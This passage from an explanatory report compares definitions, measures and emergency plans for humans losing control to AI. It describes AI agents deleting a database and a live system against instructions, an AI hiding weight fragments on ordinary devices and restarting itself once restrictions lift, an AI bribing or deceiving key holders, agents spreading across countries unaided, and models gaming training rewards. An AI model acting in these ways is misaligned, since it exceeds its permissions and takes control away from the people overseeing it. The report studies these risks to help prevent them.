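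| International report: regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Only at extreme cost | No, since OpenAI could shut the agents down | Yes, if nobody controls the AI systems |
| Singapore, 2025: no clear path to regaining control | Probably not | No | Yes, if nobody controls the AI systems |

The two scientific definitions therefore cover the outcome best, but the condition that nobody controls the AI systems leaves a gap. Suppose a ruler had AI systems that did all the work, staffed the police and obeyed his every order. Everyone else could lose all their leverage for good, and none of these definitions would necessarily apply, because the ruler would still control the AI systems.

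### Control that people give away

A second gap is that the loss-of-control chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only active loss, in which AI systems undermine human control. The report distinguishes this from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. The chapter mentions the "marginalisation" of humanity as a possible result, which is close to what the child's position would mean for humans.

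The report covers passive loss partly in a chapter on human autonomy, which is mostly about individuals. The chapter cites, for example, an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. The report considers it highly speculative that such effects could add up across the economy and politics, and finds that researchers lack methods to measure this. It discusses permanent loss and gradual loss separately, and says little about a loss that is both.

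A narrower definition excludes passive loss. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) defines loss of control as emerging only when a system simultaneously has a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and a way to evade monitoring. This suits a laboratory, which can test a model for all three. But the pension trustees who let an AI system write the report they used to judge it would not have lost control by this definition, because the system had no misaligned motive and hid nothing.

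Barrett and colleagues summarise a broader scheme by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, which is a quick and open takeover, from an accumulative one, in which AI-related threats and weaknesses build up until some trigger causes society to collapse. The trigger could be quite small. A country that would have survived a cyberattack in 2020 might not survive the same attack once its engineers no longer know how to run the grid by hand.

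In an accumulative loss, people could lose their leverage without completely losing any one source of it. Workers might keep a little bargaining power and officials a little expertise, but still be unable to stop anything. A slow loss gives people more chances to act than a sudden takeover would, but only if somebody is adding up the separate losses.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues looked at the disasters other writers described rather than choosing a definition. They reviewed 130 works and picked out passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four official definitions, and 12 of the 40 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost of the damage.

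They plotted the 12 on a chart with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm, which includes stopping the AI system from doing more. Both axes run from 0 to 100, and the researchers used economic damage to calculate the scores:

score = 100 × log(damage in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

Damage of $1 scores 0 and damage of $550 trillion scores 100. The chart has three regions:

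- **Deviation** covers damage below about $1.4 billion, a score of 62. The threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment of which cyberattacks matter nationally, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. They do not count such events as loss of control.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight scenarios fall here: two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a war, a cyberattack, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.
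- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The other four scenarios fall here, and all of them end in human extinction.

If people survived with no leverage and no way to regain it, the outcome would not fit the middle region, because they could not contain what had happened. It could fit the wording of the strict region, whose boundary is "existential catastrophe". Stix and colleagues describe this as the point where humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense. But they illustrate it only with extinction, and a footnote excludes disempowerment from their report because of its "uncertain nature".

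This gap is hard to fill because of how the researchers measured damage. They could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure on both axes. Every scenario therefore lies on the chart's diagonal, which leaves no place for a permanent loss that cost little money. If people grew richer while their share of the economy shrank to almost nothing, the damage in dollars would be negative and could not be plotted on a logarithmic scale.

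Stix and colleagues recognise both problems. Their open questions include how to treat scenarios that are severe but brief, or mild but lasting, and how to measure disempowerment that does not lead to extinction. They also warn that extinction may be overrepresented because it is easier to quantify than other outcomes.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues come closer to the question of leverage when they turn to the future. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which an AI system has, or could soon get, enough ability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. They argue that society will probably reach this state and should then expect the trigger:

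1. AI systems will keep getting more capable, and companies and governments will gain by giving them more access and more important work.
2. Restrictions on that access will become too costly to keep, or a system will get around them. Society will then be in a state of vulnerability.
3. From that point, a trigger is enough. It could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a fault with no unintended aim behind it.
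4. Nobody can guarantee that neither will ever happen, so society will very probably face a loss of control eventually.

One cited example of a pure malfunction involves older OpenAI models. When someone asked about a certain rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. The fault was harmless, but nobody had predicted it.

The first two steps are plausible, since firms already gain by giving their agents wide permissions. The last step depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a trigger stayed at 1% a year, society would have only a 37% chance of getting through a century without one, and that chance would keep falling. But if the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed 2%. A trigger is therefore bound to happen eventually only if people cannot reduce the risk quickly enough. Stix and colleagues doubt that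 they could, because every new model, use or permission changes the risk again.

Pure malfunctions are also unlikely to cause a permanent loss. A faulty program might black out a continent, but it wouldn't act to stop engineers from repairing it. The damage could still be permanent if the fault launched nuclear weapons, for example. Otherwise, a permanent loss requires either a system that acts to keep control or people who have become too dependent to take it back.

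The report recommends avoiding the state of vulnerability by keeping AI systems out of the most sensitive jobs and giving them only the access they need. If society reaches that state anyway, it would have to prevent the trigger from ever occurring, a condition the report calls "perennial suspension". By Robert Sparrow's standard, people living alongside an AI system that could take control whenever it chose would already be unfree.

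### Measuring how much say people have left

Stix and colleagues warn that it may be hard to identify the moment when people lose control. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to track a gradual loss. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter on their own. A decisive coalition is minimal if the loss of any one member would end that power.

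In a council of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems take over the seats one at a time, these coalitions change as follows.

| AI members | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
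| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The third seat matters most. Until it changes hands, the humans can outvote the AI members by voting together. Afterwards, they can't decide anything on their own or block what the AI members agree on, even though nine of the ten coalitions still include a human.

Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them. They identify three ways people can lose their say: humans drop out of decisions, AI systems gain a part in them, or AI systems control the agenda. Control of the agenda would not show up in a count of seats. If an AI system chose which three of fifty proposals reached the council, five humans could go on voting and the first row of the table would still describe them.

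In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. This could be an AI takeover, but it could also be a human dictatorship or a rule that every decision needs everyone's consent. We can tell which it is from the coalition's size and members.

In RAND's 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse the end state. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The first reason is a lack of leverage, but the other two could prevent a return even if the AI systems were willing to give up power.

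He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how broad a system's authority is. The override rate is hard to interpret because it would fall if people stopped thinking for themselves or if the recommendations improved. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, a test whose result is clearer. For example, a tax office that cannot process any returns without its AI system has lost the ability to do that work itself, whatever its override rate.

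However, coalitions measure formal say, which is different from leverage. Workers with no seat on a company's board can still win a pay rise by striking. The child king had the only vote in his kingdom but didn't know how to use it. An assessment of human agency would have to cover what people can withhold as well as what they can vote on.

Chin and colleagues start from what people manage to achieve. On their account, staying in control takes four things:

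- people can set goals and change them;
- they can find out what is happening, decide what to do and act on it;
- they have enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- the various parts of the system they rely on work towards compatible goals.

If a city's AI-run lorries had stopped and it had no human drivers, it would meet the first condition but fail the third. None of the official definitions would necessarily count that as a loss of control, so this account covers many cases that they miss.

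It is harder to say whether people have lost control when they are well looked after. If a kind AI system reliably helped people achieve their goals, they would seem to control their daily lives, as an airline passenger controls her journey. They might still have no influence over the future of civilisation. Bales calls this disenfranchisement. If the system stopped being kind, they would discover that their control had depended on its kindness.

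### Emergency plans and the leverage they assume

Any plan for regaining control assumes that people still have some leverage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the international report's definition of loss of control, but separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Governments need a plan for regaining control only in the first kind of case, because in the second no response could work. Gruetzemacher notes that the impossible cases would not always end in extinction, and could also mean the permanent, "complete marginalization of humanity". He therefore treats a total loss of human leverage only as an outcome to prevent.

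His response plans cut off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that AI systems need. The measures get harsher as the danger grows, and they differ depending on whether an AI system is resisting people or several systems are out of control without aiming to resist.

| Severity | If an AI system is resisting | If nobody intended the breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Watch it more closely, isolate it, send other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints |
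| Class 1 | Cut networks and deny it computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks |
| Class 2 | Shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across several countries at once |

Most of these measures assume that the authorities can reach the machines. Gruetzemacher points out that they may not be able to if a capable system has spread to ordinary people's devices. He describes a system that hides pieces of its weights on these devices, along with a small program that reads the news. When the news suggests that governments are lifting their restrictions, the program reassembles the pieces and restarts the system. People would therefore have to find and remove such a system, not just contain it, before restoring normal service.

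The plan is least convincing for gradual loss. Gruetzemacher places growing dependence on AI in the right-hand column, for which he recommends circuit breakers. A circuit breaker suits a crash that takes minutes, like the stock market crash in 2010. Dependence that builds up over ten years never causes the sudden change that would trip one. RAND's tests could supply a threshold. A hospital that failed an exercise without AI could not give its AI systems more work until it passed, though this pause would not bring back doctors who had already retired.

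His ideas for prevention are stronger. Robots' hardware could require regular cryptographic permission from a facility that people run. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown that no hacker could bypass, and restarting them could require two people on site. On Emerson's theory, these measures might work because they deliberately keep AI systems dependent on something only humans can give. That dependence would survive even if robots did every job better than people.

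This safeguard could fail if an AI system bribed or deceived the people who hold the keys, or if a factory built robots without the lock. Gruetzemacher accepts that many such measures would have limited effect unless countries adopted them worldwide. He also wants governments to secure supplies of food, medicine and power, because leaders who expected a shutdown to starve their citizens would be unlikely to order one.

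Two RAND reports from 2025 deal more with institutions. Gruetzemacher summarises one as emphasising organisational readiness and coordination, and the other as setting out what governments need in place before they can respond. This approach assumes that officials can still give orders and that companies and agencies will carry them out. RAND's technical options, such as shutting down the internet, also assume that armed forces and network operators will follow orders. In the scenario Cotra published in August, governments and armies already depend on the rogue systems by the time anyone needs such a plan.

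Other planners concentrate on early warning. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes seven indicators, which Chin and colleagues list as scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, wrongly generalised goals, and drift in a model's behaviour. The list is useful, since several of these appeared in the July attack. But all seven concern what AI systems do, so a country could hand over its last power station to AI without triggering any of them.

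A warning also helps only if somebody can act on it. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose an international monitoring body, independent of AI companies, that would look for traces of runaway agents from outside. They consider internet traffic to large cloud providers the most reliable place to look, because advanced agents need those providers' computers to run. This also gives humans leverage, since a provider that can detect an agent can usually cut it off. That leverage would shrink as more agents ran on local machines, and Bollinger and colleagues warn that the opportunity may be closing.

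For the near term, they worry more about agents that institutions install on purpose. In December 2025, an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. They also found that as an agent proves useful, people review its work less critically and gradually hand it authority they never meant to give.

### How likely and how soon

Few estimates separate a permanent loss of leverage from extinction. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question. Because the question combined the two outcomes, a researcher who expected people to live contentedly but permanently under AI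 control could have given the same answer as one who expected extinction.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate does keep them apart. He multiplied his probabilities for a chain of events up to 2070:

- developers are able to build advanced AI that plans and acts for itself (65%);
- they have strong incentives to do so (80%);
- aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use (40%);
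- some of the misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%);
- this grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).

The product is about 5.4%. Carlsmith then gave a 95% chance that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe, whether or not people survived, which lowered the estimate to about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experts disagree because they have different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and how people will use it. In February it judged that AI systems could not yet operate alone for long enough to cause a loss of control, and that they could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves. By the summer, Palisade's agent had spread across four countries without help, and OpenAI's agents had kept up an attack for days. Sceptics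 can no longer rely much on those limits, but neither case shows that AI systems have the lasting aims that a permanent takeover would probably require.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Narayanan and Kapoor argued more carefully that year that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no earlier AI catastrophes to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so any figure, whether 5% or close to zero, mostly expresses how worried someone feels.

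In 2023, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans would die from one within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete. About half of his takeover probability therefore covered futures in which AI systems ran the world and most people survived, at least for that decade. He warned that his numbers changed from day to day.

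He has since become much more worried about how soon this could happen. In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well, and that they are learning to game the scoring. After the flash crash, American exchanges took about three years to bring in a lasting rule, even though they still controlled every computer involved.
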